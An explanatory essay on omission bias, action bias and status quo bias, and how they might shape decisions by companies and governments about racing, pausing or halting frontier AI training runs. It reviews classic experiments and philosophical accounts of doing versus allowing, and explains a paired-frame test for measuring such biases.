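# Action bias and omission bias in decisions about racing, pausing or intervening on AI

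## What action bias and omission bias are

Omission bias and action bias are two errors people make when they decide whether to intervene. People with an omission bias accept more harm from inaction than they would from action. People with an action bias act even when doing nothing would serve them at least as well. Research on such effects goes back to the early 1980s, and much of it consists of questionnaires about topics such as shares, vaccines and pollution. Either bias might help explain how companies and governments choose the pace of AI development.

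A hypothetical company is building a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models in existence. The model is partway through a *training run*, the weeks or months in which thousands of computer chips process huge amounts of text and practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers to make it better at them. The company tests copies of the unfinished model along the way, and one copy writes working code for a cyberattack, long before anyone expected it could. The run will continue overnight unless a director at the company orders a halt. The company has not yet made a *release*, which would let outsiders use the model through an app, a paid service or files that anyone can download.

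Letting the run continue is an *omission*, because the director does not intervene. Ordering a halt is a *commission*, an intervention that changes the course of events. Continuing is also the *default*, which is whatever happens if the decision-maker does nothing. Company rules could reverse this by stopping every run at each test until a director signed it off. A halt would then be the default, and signing would be the commission.

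Now suppose the director estimates a 4 in 100 chance of a serious incident if the run continues. (The numbers are invented and leave out money.) A two-week halt for repairs would cut that to 1 in 100, but the director sees a 2 in 100 chance that a less careful rival would take the lead during the halt and cause an equally serious incident. Halting therefore carries a total risk of about 3 in 100. If the director wants only to avoid an incident, but still lets the run continue because an incident at the rival would feel like the director's own doing, the director is showing *omission bias*. This means judging or choosing a harmful omission more favourably than an equally or less harmful act, without a reason that justifies the difference.

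If the rival's figure rises from 2 to 4 in 100, halting becomes the worse option, at about 5 in 100. A director who halts anyway, because a worrying result seems to require a response, shows *action bias*, a preference for acting even when not acting has an equal or better expected outcome.

The omission case is modelled on an earlier vaccination experiment by Baron and Ritov, summarised in their *Reference points and omission bias* (1994). They asked subjects to imagine that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. Any vaccine risk up to 9 in 10,000 would leave the child safer, but the highest risk most subjects would accept was well below that. These subjects' average limit was about 5 in 10,000, so they would use the vaccine only if it was about half as likely to kill the child as the flu.

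The term "action bias" is newer than "omission bias". In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) observe that people like to act, often for good reasons, and they reserve the word "bias" for cases where people carry this preference into situations where those reasons don't apply. In their surveys of hypothetical environmental decisions, respondents who could help one of two sites chose to improve one rather than prevent the other from getting worse, even though which site counted as improved was an arbitrary matter of wording.

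### When keeping things as they are takes an action

*Status quo bias*, which is often confused with omission bias, is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present state, whether or not keeping it takes action. In the standard early work, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave students choices such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a neutral list of investments, while others read that much of the money was already in one of them. Options were more popular when they were described as the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that an option chosen half the time in a neutral choice between two options would be chosen 59% of the time if it were the status quo.

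Their definition of the status quo covers both "doing nothing" and keeping one's current decision. These usually coincide, because most things stay as they are if nobody acts, but contracts lapse, temporary laws expire and budgets run out. The table shows which result each bias would favour for an imaginary safety team at an AI company.

| Situation | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
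| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's budget continues unless someone cuts it | The team continues | The team continues |
| The budget runs out unless someone renews it | The team closes | The team continues |
| Someone must sign either a renewal or a closure | Neither result | The team continues |
| A company with no safety team will get one of two new designs, and design A goes ahead unless someone objects | Design A | Neither result |

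*Status-quo and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) tested omission bias separately from status quo bias, using cases like those in the lower three rows. Fifty subjects chose between pairs of options, such as two insurance policies with different terms, after adjusting them until they seemed about equally good. Each pair was offered in nine versions, which varied which option was the status quo and which required an action. When a subject's choice changed between two versions that differed only in which option required an action, 72% of the changes were towards inaction. When the versions differed only in which option was the status quo, 51% of the changes favoured the status quo, about what chance would give. That figure was 62% when both options required an action, which does indicate a preference for the status quo.

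This is decent evidence that much of what looks like a preference for the status quo is reluctance to act. It is weaker evidence that the reluctance is strong, because changing which option required action flipped the choice in only about one comparison in four. The options were also near-equal by design, so subjects lost little by following the default. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the status quo had less influence on people who more strongly preferred one of the options. If this carries over to AI, defaults should most affect decision-makers who are nearly undecided, and have little effect on a director with firm views about the danger.

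Omission bias and status quo bias can each occur without the other. Baron and Ritov report that Schweitzer found omission bias when no option was the status quo, and status quo bias when no option was an omission. Organ donation is an example from outside the laboratory. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes how people who are not donors tend to go along when enrolment is the default, and so leave their own status quo by doing nothing.

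### What makes a preference a bias

To count as biased, a choice has to fall short of some standard. It isn't enough that the choice turned out badly or that the person judging it would have chosen differently. Researchers in this field use two standards.

One standard for calling a tendency a bias is its results. Baron and Ritov call omission bias a bias because it stops people from achieving their own goals. They add that people can be fully aware of the tendency, and even approve of it, and still be worse off because of it. This standard is natural, but applying it requires some idea of what each option leads to. Subjects in the vaccine experiment were given the death rates, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI training run.

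The other standard is consistency, which needs no forecast. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take it from the ordinary theory of rational choice: the order of the options and the labels on them should not change what a person picks. An example comes from Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*. A plant does an amount of environmental harm, H, and provides J jobs. People decline to close it, which implies that J jobs are worth more to them than avoiding H. The same people may also refuse a new plant nearby that would bring J jobs at a third of the harm, which implies that J jobs are worth less to them than avoiding H/3. Both cannot be true. (They could be if losing a job hurts a family more than never getting the offer, but then the outcomes differ, and somebody should say so.)

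The director can make the equivalent check with a *paired-frame test*, which presents the same choice twice with the default reversed to see whether the preferred outcome changes. A director who accepts the default both times, letting the run continue in one case and stop in the other, is responding to the default rather than the risk. The test can reveal this inconsistency without showing which of the two answers was wrong.

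Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, similarly asks whether you would still prefer an option if you learned that it was not the status quo. If you would, because it is better on other grounds, you are probably not showing the bias. Nebel also argues that favouring the status quo can be fully rational, and so uses "bias" without implying a fault. Most of this literature does imply a fault. For example, Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference.

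Bostrom and Ord also show how hard it is to prove that someone is biased. In a well-known experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although around half should have received the one they liked less. Bostrom and Ord do not count this as a clear error, because the students may have come to prefer what they were given. They are readier to suspect bias when someone judges what would be best for people in general, because the judge's own attachments should not decide that question. For example, an AI researcher can love working on a project without being biased, but their estimate of whether the project is good for the world could be biased by that attachment.

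An *incentive*, by contrast, is a reward or penalty that falls on the person deciding. If the director's bonus depends on finishing the run by March, the director may judge correctly that letting it continue is in their own interest. The company or the public may be worse off, but the director has made no error of judgement. Patt and Zeckhauser make the same distinction when they say that people like to affect outcomes "quite apart from agency considerations", where agency means deciding on behalf of others while having interests of one's own.

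A director might let a run continue because of bias, because a bonus depends on it, or because they have thought it through and consider the risk worth taking. These cases look the same from outside. Reversing the default might change the biased director's decision but should do little to sway the one with a bonus at stake. Changing the bonus might sway the second director but should do little to the first. Neither change would sway the third, and anyone who disagrees with that director has to argue about the risk.

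### The choices and who makes them

The halt is one of many decisions about AI. Executives and boards of *frontier companies*, which develop the most capable models, choose how fast to go. Investors and chip suppliers can also influence this choice by withholding money or hardware. *Racing* means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting development, and several proposals in 2026 addressed it. A *pause* is a temporary halt to some or all training, testing or release.

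Governments decide whether to regulate, which includes deciding to leave a bill unpassed or a rule unenforced. They can also join the race by funding data centres or restricting what rivals can buy. Researchers decide what to publish. A paper on a model's weaknesses helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and nobody can take back model files once others have copied them. Employees and outside testers who find a danger decide whether to speak out, and to whom.

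Defaults are easier to identify in some of these cases than in others. An employee who does nothing stays silent, and a parliament that does nothing leaves the law as it was. But people dispute whether a company that keeps racing is "doing nothing". Feldman and colleagues note the same problem in research on struggling projects, where people can describe either continuing or quitting as the action.

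### Two opposite suspicions

People making these decisions may be drifting into danger. Because the chips are already running and the next model is already scheduled, continuing can feel like doing nothing, and people may give less weight to any harm that results than to the harm a halt might do. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give a reason to think this bias could be stronger at work than in a questionnaire. Their subjects were always told the alternatives, whereas people at work may never notice they have a choice.

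The opposite suspicion is that people rush to build or regulate because others reward visible action. A product launch or a new law gets much more attention than a launch that a company sensibly postponed. According to *Why do we prefer doing something to doing nothing?*, an explainer on The Decision Lab's behavioural-science website, Patt and Zeckhauser described politicians who pass showy but rather ineffective environmental rules to make an impression. By the definitions above, a politician who wins votes this way is responding to an incentive. To count as action bias, the urge to act would have to persist when nobody is watching or offering a reward.

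Both suspicions can be true of the same person, who might be too slow to act on one question and too quick on another. Either is also convenient to raise against an opponent. Bostrom and Ord concede that the people they accuse of favouring the status quo could accuse them of favouring novelty. In the climate debate, Patt and Zeckhauser saw economists advise gradual steps and ecologists advise unprecedented action. Each camp was convinced that it was being rational and that the other's discipline had narrowed its view.

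There is little direct evidence about either bias in decisions about AI. In 2025 Roy-Stang and Davies reviewed biases that might affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers under twenty headings, but neither omission bias nor action bias has its own heading. The closest are the bystander effect, in which each witness to a problem is less likely to help when others are present, and normalcy bias, the expectation that things will go on as usual despite warnings. Roy-Stang and Davies mostly reason about how findings from other fields could apply to AI, and they suggest experiments to test this, including field studies inside AI companies and government agencies.

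## Which option counts as doing nothing: racing or pausing

Suppose a company speeds up work on its next model. One critic might blame action bias, because the company is building something dangerous when it could wait. Another might blame omission bias, because the company is already building and won't step in to stop itself. If the company paused instead, critics could call that action bias because it intervened to stop the work, or omission bias because it held off on building. Since either bias can explain either choice, neither can be used to predict decisions about AI until somebody specifies which option counts as the omission.

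Whether racing or pausing counts as doing nothing depends on which of two natural baselines is used. Compared with never building AI, building is the action, because it requires engineers to write code and executives to buy chips. But a company with a training run under way already has staff, contracts and a schedule, and the work continues unless someone stops it. Compared with what will happen tomorrow if nobody decides anything, halting is therefore the action. Omission bias favours racing and action bias favours pausing on this second baseline, and the predictions are reversed on the first.

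### Three criteria for an omission

People who call something an omission may mean that the person did not intervene in the course of events, did what everyone expected, or did what their role or duty required. In everyday cases, all three are usually true together. For example, a stranger who walks past a quiet house has not intervened, surprised anyone or neglected a duty. In decisions about AI, an option often fits some of these meanings but not others.

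The first criterion is whether the person intervened. In the philosopher Alan Donagan's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the test is whether the outcome would have occurred if the person had "abstained from intervening in the course of nature". One way to apply this is to imagine that the person was asleep at the time. By this criterion, a director who lets a run continue, a legislature that passes no law and a researcher who stays silent all omit to act.

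The answer depends on who we imagine asleep and for how long. If everyone at the company fell asleep, the run might last the night, but it would eventually stop because chips fail, programs crash and nobody would be awake to fix them. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that keeping a harmful process going when it would otherwise have stopped counts as doing harm, while failing to stop a process that would have continued by itself counts as allowing harm. By that standard, a director who doesn't intervene tonight allows whatever harm follows, but a company that maintains the run for three months does the harm.

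Warren Quinn would judge the director more harshly. In Quinn's example, you are on a train heading towards some drowning people you want to save, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run so that you can reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because you want the train to keep moving for your own purpose. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would merely have let the person die. A director who lets the run continue because they want the finished model is like the passenger who wants the train to keep moving. This may be the right view of responsibility, but it makes bias hard to measure, because the same behaviour can count as an act or an omission depending on the person's motive.

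A common defence of racing is that someone else will build the technology anyway. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years before founding an AI company, said in June 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not". The essay *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark. Musk added that the choice was between being a spectator and a participant. He thus treated the race as what happens by default and joining it as the action.

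A company that builds a dangerous model is acting, even if it is certain that a rival would have built the same model. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, a colleague called Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The victim would have died either way, yet Franz clearly killed the victim and did not merely allow the death. Some people suggest that a company adds nothing by building what a rival would have built. What rivals would do does affect how much risk the company adds, but that is an argument about consequences, and it needs evidence about the rivals.

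If a company halts a run that would have helped to find new medicines, the halt is a commission, but it doesn't follow that the company has harmed the patients. Jeff McMahan describes someone whose accountant misunderstands an instruction and is about to give 10% of that person's income to a poor village. The person phones to stop the payment. The call is an action, but McMahan says the caller merely allows the villagers to die, because the help was the caller's own and had not yet taken effect. A company that halts its own run is in much the same position. But a government that orders the halt is blocking help that somebody else would have given, which counts as doing harm on McMahan's account.

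The second possible meaning of "doing nothing" is doing what people expect. It comes from *norm theory*, according to which a bad outcome feels worse when it follows from abnormal conduct. Feldman and colleagues explain that what seems normal depends on what the person did before, what the situation calls for and what other people do, so inaction often seems normal, but not always. They describe research by Zeelenberg and others in which a decision followed an earlier loss, so people expected a response. The usual tendency to regret action more than inaction weakened and sometimes reversed. Similarly, an alarming test result at an AI company might make halting the run the expected response, so that letting it continue would seem abnormal.

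What counts as doing nothing also depends on the pace people expect. Feldman and colleagues suggest that in a very active society, people may see a modest action as too little, or even as inaction. If every frontier company released a new model each quarter, one that released two a year might seem inactive. Labels can also affect which option people choose. When Feldman and Wong studied decisions about whether to put more money into a failing project, people leaned towards whichever option was described as the action. If this carries over to AI, calling a halt "taking action" might make it more popular after a bad result, whereas omission bias would predict the opposite.

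The remaining criterion is role or duty. Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. People also judge the same conduct differently depending on the person's role. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the person causing harm and the victim, including whether one was the other's superior. According to Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), the subjects blamed a superior much more than an employee for the same harmful action.

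Defining an omission by reference to duty risks circular reasoning. Cushman and others found that people's moral judgement of a behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing harm. If critics call racing "doing harm" partly because they already disapprove of it, they can't use that label to justify their disapproval. Duties in AI are also unsettled. Fiona Woollard argues that whether designers and users of machines do or allow harm depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

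The table applies the three criteria to four cases. Each cell answers whether the conduct counts as doing nothing.

| Case | Not intervening | Doing what people expect | Keeping to one's role or duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company continues a run | Yes for a director deciding tonight, no for the company over several months | Yes, unless an alarming test has made people expect a halt | Yes, unless the company promised to halt after such a result |
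| A company halts a run | No | No, unless an alarming test has made people expect a halt | Yes, unless the company owes someone the finished model |
| A legislature passes no law | Yes | Yes, unless a disaster has made people expect a law | Yes, unless a constitution or an earlier law requires one |
| A researcher stays silent about a danger | Yes | Yes where staff rarely speak out, no where they routinely report problems | Yes, unless reporting dangers is part of the job |

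The sharpest disagreement is over a company that promised to halt at a certain level of danger and then let the training run continue, because the company broke its promise even though the director did not touch anything. Duty can also fail to show which option is the omission. A company with no such promise and no customers waiting breaches no duty whether it continues or halts. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but whose job is to report dangers, may breach a duty by reporting or by staying silent.

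Not intervening is the most useful criterion for "doing nothing" when measuring bias, because observers can often agree on what would happen if a particular person did not intervene, even when they disagree about what is normal or right. Expectations and duties still matter, because they may cause people to favour an option or give them a good reason to. Legal rules about which side must prove its case add further duties.

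But racing is the default only for some people and decisions. It is the default for a director with a training run in progress, but not for an investor considering a new AI company or a government deciding whether to pay for a data centre. Even inside a frontier company, much of racing consists of new commitments, such as ordering more chips or starting the next run. Omission bias could help explain why a run continues after a bad test, but it is a poor explanation for doubling the company's computing power, unless earlier contracts made the doubling automatic.

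### How the paired-frame test works

The paired-frame test avoids some of this argument by stating the default outright and then reversing it. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version, built to test language models. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The friend either waits for the driver's instruction or will go ahead unless the driver stops them. A driver who answers "no" to intervening in both versions leaves the deer suffering in the first and lets it be killed in the second. The test therefore separates whether the driver intervenes from whether the deer is killed.

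For a training run, the steps are:

1. Fix the two outcomes: the run starts on Monday, or it does not.
2. Ask the director, "The run will start only if you approve it. Will you approve it?" This is the approval frame.
3. On a separate occasion, ask, "The run will start unless you stop it. Will you stop it?" This is the veto frame. The model, the risks and everything else stay the same.
4. Compare the outcomes the director chose, not the words. "No" prevents the run in the approval frame and permits it in the veto frame, so a director who wants the same outcome both times has to give opposite answers.

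There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Approve it? | Stop it? | Result in the approval frame | Result in the veto frame | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No run | Run | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Run | No run | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Run | Run | Consistent preference for the run |
| No | Yes | No run | No run | Consistent preference against the run |

In their reversal test, Bostrom and Ord ask an opponent of a change whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. The paired-frame test instead keeps the same two outcomes and changes only which one happens by default.

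With many pairs of answers, Lee and colleagues calculate three rates. If *n* is the number of complete pairs, then:

- omission bias rate = (number of no–no pairs) / *n*
- action bias rate = (number of yes–yes pairs) / *n*
- frame-consistent rate = (number of yes–no pairs + number of no–yes pairs) / *n*

Every complete pair falls into exactly one of these groups, so the three counts add up to *n* and the three rates to 1. Suppose 40 directors take the test. Fourteen say no twice, 4 say yes twice, 12 favour the run both times and 10 oppose it both times. The rates are 14/40 = 0.35, 4/40 = 0.10 and (12 + 10)/40 = 0.55.

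All three rates are necessary because omission bias can fall without decisions improving. If ten of the no–no directors switched to yes–yes, the omission bias rate would drop to 0.10, but the number of inconsistent directors would stay the same. Similarly, one language model in the study had both the lowest omission bias rate and the highest action bias rate.

Careless answers can also look like bias. A director who tossed a coin for each answer would answer no–no a quarter of the time and yes–yes a quarter of the time. An omission bias rate of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of a preference for inaction unless the action bias rate is clearly lower. The gap between the two rates is more informative, and among the 40 directors it is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.

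This gap is also the amount by which reversing the default raises the share of runs that start. In the approval frame, the run starts for the 16 directors who say yes, or 40%. In the veto frame, it starts for the 26 who say no, or 65%, which is an increase of 25 percentage points. The increase always equals the gap because consistent directors add equally to both shares, no–no directors add only to the veto share and yes–yes directors add only to the approval share. A company could therefore estimate the gap by asking different directors in each frame, so that no one has an earlier answer to remember, though it could not tell which directors were inconsistent.

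### When the default should matter

A no–no pair shows that the default changed the outcome the director chose. Calling this a bias also requires showing that nothing else relevant changed with the default. Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that this is quite difficult to arrange. They were criticising experiments on moral dilemmas, but most of their objections apply to training runs.

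One problem is that a default can carry information. If someone else has already decided that a run should go ahead, they may know something the director does not. Suppose 10 in every 100 proposed runs are dangerous, and the director will accept a risk of up to 5%. In the approval frame, nobody has checked the run, so the risk is 10% and the director says no. In the veto frame, a safety team has checked every proposal and scheduled only those that passed. The team catches 8 of the 10 dangerous runs and passes all 90 safe ones, so 2 of the 92 scheduled runs are dangerous, a risk of about 2%. The director again says no, this time to a veto, and the run starts. The test would record omission bias, although both answers follow from the same 5% limit.

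The remedy is to make sure the default carries no information, for example by choosing it at random, and to tell the director how it was chosen. Some real defaults are evidence about the risk, such as a safety team's approval. But a director would be mistaken to treat a start date as evidence if someone picked it six months ago because the chips would be free.

Stopping can also cost more than not starting. Suppose the director thinks a run would do $2 million more harm than good. Refusing approval costs nothing, because another team can use the chips, but cancelling the night before leaves them idle, at a cost of $5 million. The director should therefore refuse approval if asked for it, but should not cancel a run planned for the next day, which is another reasonable no–no pair. A fair test would make the cost of preventing the run the same in both frames. Money the company has already spent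 should not count, because it is gone either way.

The same question arises in a medical example from Baron and Ritov. Many people would not stop a patient's life-sustaining treatment, even though they would not have started it in an otherwise identical case. Baron and Ritov present this as a bias, but whether it is one depends on how similar the cases really are. Stopping treatment might, for example, distress a family more than never offering it.

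Authority may also differ between the frames. In the moral dilemmas that Baron and Goodwin discuss, experimenters often reverse the default by adding another person who is about to act. For example, a railway worker is about to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and a bystander has to decide whether to stop the worker. This changes which moral rules apply, because the rule against killing is much stronger than any rule requiring a bystander to prevent a killing. Overruling someone can also provoke retaliation, break a rule or make people in charge less willing to take responsibility in future. In the veto frame, a director might similarly have to overrule the head of research, while in the approval frame the decision was the director's from the start.

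This objection affects some of the classic evidence. In one experiment by Ritov and Baron, an investment manager offers to move two clients' money into another company's shares. Frank doesn't object and the money moves, while Henry objects and keeps the old shares. Each finds out that the other choice would have left him $1,200 better off. Across this story and four like it, 14 of the 20 subjects usually thought that the person who objected would feel worse, and 4 usually thought the opposite. Henry acted to keep things as they were, so a dislike of change can't explain the result. But he also rejected a professional's suggestion, and people may have expected him to regret that.

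Their experiment with insurance policies and other paired options makes reluctance to overrule people a less likely explanation for omission bias in general. In some versions there was no existing policy and no proposed change to object to. When choices conflicted in those versions, 67% of the conflicts favoured inaction, compared with 71% in versions where subjects had to make a change or object to one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these choices were hypothetical and couldn't hurt anyone's feelings, and overruling a colleague on an expensive project could matter much more.

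Omission bias always appears as answering "no" to both questions, so a person who tends to say "no" will seem to prefer inaction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) makes a related point about language models, that a yes-or-no answer combines the judgement, the word and the word's position on the page. This may be a smaller problem with people. In experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose method Lee and colleagues follow, language models leaned towards "no" but human participants did not, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). An easy safeguard is still to replace some of the questions with ones like "Will you let the run go ahead?", where "yes" means not intervening.

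A director may say no to both questions in a perfectly matched pair because they accept a moral rule against causing harm through their own actions. Baron and Goodwin note that anyone who applied "first, do no harm" consistently would seem biased against action. The director's answers follow the rule consistently even though they favor different outcomes. Comparing the answers can't settle whether the rule is a good enough reason for them, which is a question for moral argument.

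A practical way for a company to test whether the default affects its decisions is to experiment on small, routine runs. It could use a lottery to decide which runs need approval and which go ahead unless vetoed. The same director would decide on both kinds, with the same safety review, authority and cancellation costs. If more runs went ahead under the veto rule, the default would be the likely cause. Nobody can run this experiment on a decision such as whether the whole industry should pause, because that decision may come up only once and no single person sets the default.

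## Why harm from inaction is judged more lightly

Psychologists have found that omission bias can affect both how people judge others and what they choose themselves, but the effect on judgement is larger. A director who lets a dangerous training run continue is making a choice, which the board or the public may judge afterwards.

### The founding experiments

In the classic experiment on judgement, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), 57 students read a story about John, a club tennis player who is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it unprompted. In every ending John wants Lendl to get a stomach ache,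 and Lendl does get one.

The students rated John's immorality in each ending, and 65% rated the silence as less bad than the recommendations. Only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects an acquaintance, either by lying to the police or by staying silent while they blame the wrong driver. In this story, 68% rated the silence as less bad, and nobody rated it as worse. Among students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale. The students saw the endings side by side and had to write down their reasons, so their ratings were considered opinions.

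Spranca and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they asked what people should do. They told 48 subjects about an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of comparisons, subjects rated doing nothing above the treatment. When the researchers swapped the two risks, subjects rated the treatment above doing nothing in only 2% of comparisons. So subjects were biased towards inaction, but they usually favoured the lower risk. The results were similar whether subjects imagined being the doctor, the patient or a public-health official.

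The flu vaccine experiment described earlier, in which the disease would kill 10 in 10,000 children, comes from *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990). Twenty subjects ticked every vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate. The highest rate they accepted averaged 5.5 in 10,000 for their own child and 5.8 for a law requiring vaccination, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

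Ritov and Baron then tested a version in which the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. The average limit for subjects' own children rose to 7.1. Vaccinating was the same action in both versions, so a dislike of acting can't explain the rise. People seem to have been more willing to accept a death the vaccine failed to prevent than one it caused. In another version, the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu, and Baron and Ritov report that this sharply reduced the bias.

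But even 7.1 is well below 9, the highest rate on the list at which vaccinating would still save lives. Fear of causing a death can't explain that gap, because the failing vaccine killed nobody. The gap was about 1.9, compared with about 3.5 for the original answers, so more than half of the apparent reluctance remained. Something else was lowering people's answers, possibly the way the question was asked.

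Uncertainty about who would be harmed made people more reluctant to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron told subjects that only 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to dying from the vaccine, that no test could identify them, and that the overall risk from flu was unchanged. The average limit for subjects' own children fell from 5.5 to about 4.4. Describing a similar group susceptible to flu had no significant effect. Ritov and Baron suggest that people want to find missing information before they act, and so hold back even when they can't get it. A director with a good estimate of the total risk might likewise hesitate to halt a run because nobody knows which rival would benefit.

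### What causes the difference

The best-supported explanation is that people see omissions as weaker causes of harm than actions. Twenty-six students judged John's silence more lightly and gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that he did more to cause the stomach ache by recommending the dressing than by staying silent, and that this justified their ratings. Students who made no moral distinction more often said that his causal role was the same in both cases. These answers could be excuses that the students thought of afterwards, so Spranca and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied features of a story.

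One of its stories is about a soldier who wants to miss a radio message ordering a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it alone. In another, the soldier happens to be standing in front of the antenna, blocking the signal, and doesn't move. The soldier does nothing in either ending, but when the antenna points the wrong way, the message would fail to arrive even if the soldier were absent. Of the 27 subjects, 14 rated blocking the signal as worse and none rated it as better.

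People therefore seem to ask whether the harm would have happened if the person had not been there. Spranca and colleagues think this is the wrong question, because the soldier *is* there, knows about the antenna and could fix it. They argue that people should ask whether another available choice would have changed the outcome.

This way of thinking about causes may not be specific to morality. Cushman and Young (2011) compare John, who rolls a ball into some pins, with Jane, who lets a ball roll into them. People might call John more of a cause of the pins falling, although nobody has done anything wrong. Cushman and Young propose that the difference in moral judgements comes from ordinary judgements about cause and intention.

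Judgments about rules can also influence judgments about causes. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that people select causes partly by asking who broke a rule. If Bob promised to water some plants and didn't, people tend to say that Bob's failure killed them, although everyone else failed to water them too. For the same reason, a company might benefit less from omission bias if it promised to halt at a certain level of danger and didn't.

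Another explanation is that people infer weaker intentions from inaction. This is often sensible, because someone who stays silent may be shy or confused, while recommending the dressing takes some effort. To remove this difference, Spranca and colleagues wrote an ending in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 36 subjects, 33 said John's intention was the same in this ending as in the one where he did recommend it. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse.

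That is about 30%, compared with 65% in the original experiment. The new version also asked the question differently and didn't say whether Lendl got ill, so intention may not account for the whole drop. Intention probably explains some of the original effect, but it can't explain the judgements of the remaining ten.

Responses to a story about a runaway train support the same conclusion, because subjects blamed harmful action more consistently than they credited helpful action. Of 32 subjects, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards three workers than to leave it heading towards three. If action simply revealed stronger intentions, subjects should also have ranked switching the train away from three workers and towards two above leaving a train heading towards two. Only 10 did, and 9 ranked it below.

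People may also choose omissions because they expect less blame for them. *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this with a game played for real money. One player, the owner, had a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so both did worse than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

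When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the time run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, 51% let it run out. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% without the threat of punishment to 49% with it. The takers who let the time run out had guessed well how third players would react. In the first experiment, third players deducted about 21 cents on average for taking 90 cents but only 14 for letting the time run out. That left the taker with about 69 cents in the first case and 71 in the second, so the apparently wasteful option paid slightly better.

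DeScioli and his co-authors concluded that omission is better understood as a strategy than as a bias. Baron (2011), in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?*, objected that letting a timer run out can look like inattention or indecision, so the third players may have been lenient because they were unsure of the taker's intentions. In a follow-up to the game, takers had to click to get the 85 cents, and third players deducted about 30 cents for the same division of the money. This result fits both Baron's explanation and the strategic one.

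Baron also pointed out that parents are more likely to be punished for refusing a vaccine than for accepting one, yet some still prefer to refuse. A wish to avoid blame also does not explain why those who assign blame are more lenient towards omissions. Still, the game shows that the prospect of punishment can change how often people choose an omission, and people who choose one for that reason are responding to an incentive.

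People may judge omissions more leniently partly because omissions are harder to prove. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, argue that accusing someone can harm the accuser unless others support the accusation, and that doing nothing usually leaves little evidence of a choice. In their experiments, some characters "opted out" of rescuing a victim by pressing a button that did nothing to the victim. Subjects judged these characters as harshly as characters who directly caused a death.

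This is surprising because the button caused no harm, though pressing it might also suggest a firmer intention or count as an action. Spranca and colleagues found little evidence that being easy to detect matters on its own. In one of their stories, a shopper takes someone else's $20, either where bystanders can see it or where they can't. Only 4 of 27 subjects thought that taking it visibly was worse. People may care more about evidence that someone made a choice than about how likely that person was to be caught.

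Groups may also punish acts more because doing so takes less effort. When someone drops litter on a beach, it is easier to punish that person than everyone who walked past without picking it up. Handfield and colleagues tested this explanation in money games with 580 players, in which harm occurred only if some players caused damage and others failed to repair it. In one version, two players caused the damage and only one failed to repair it, so punishing the omission was more efficient. Players still tended to punish the two who had acted more. Efficiency had a smaller effect, and players also punished a substantial number of omissions.

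### How large the effect is

The original experiments were small and mostly used students. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the stories about the tennis player and the witness with 313 American adults recruited online. Each participant read only one ending of each story, which answered critics who suspected that the effect appeared only when people saw both.

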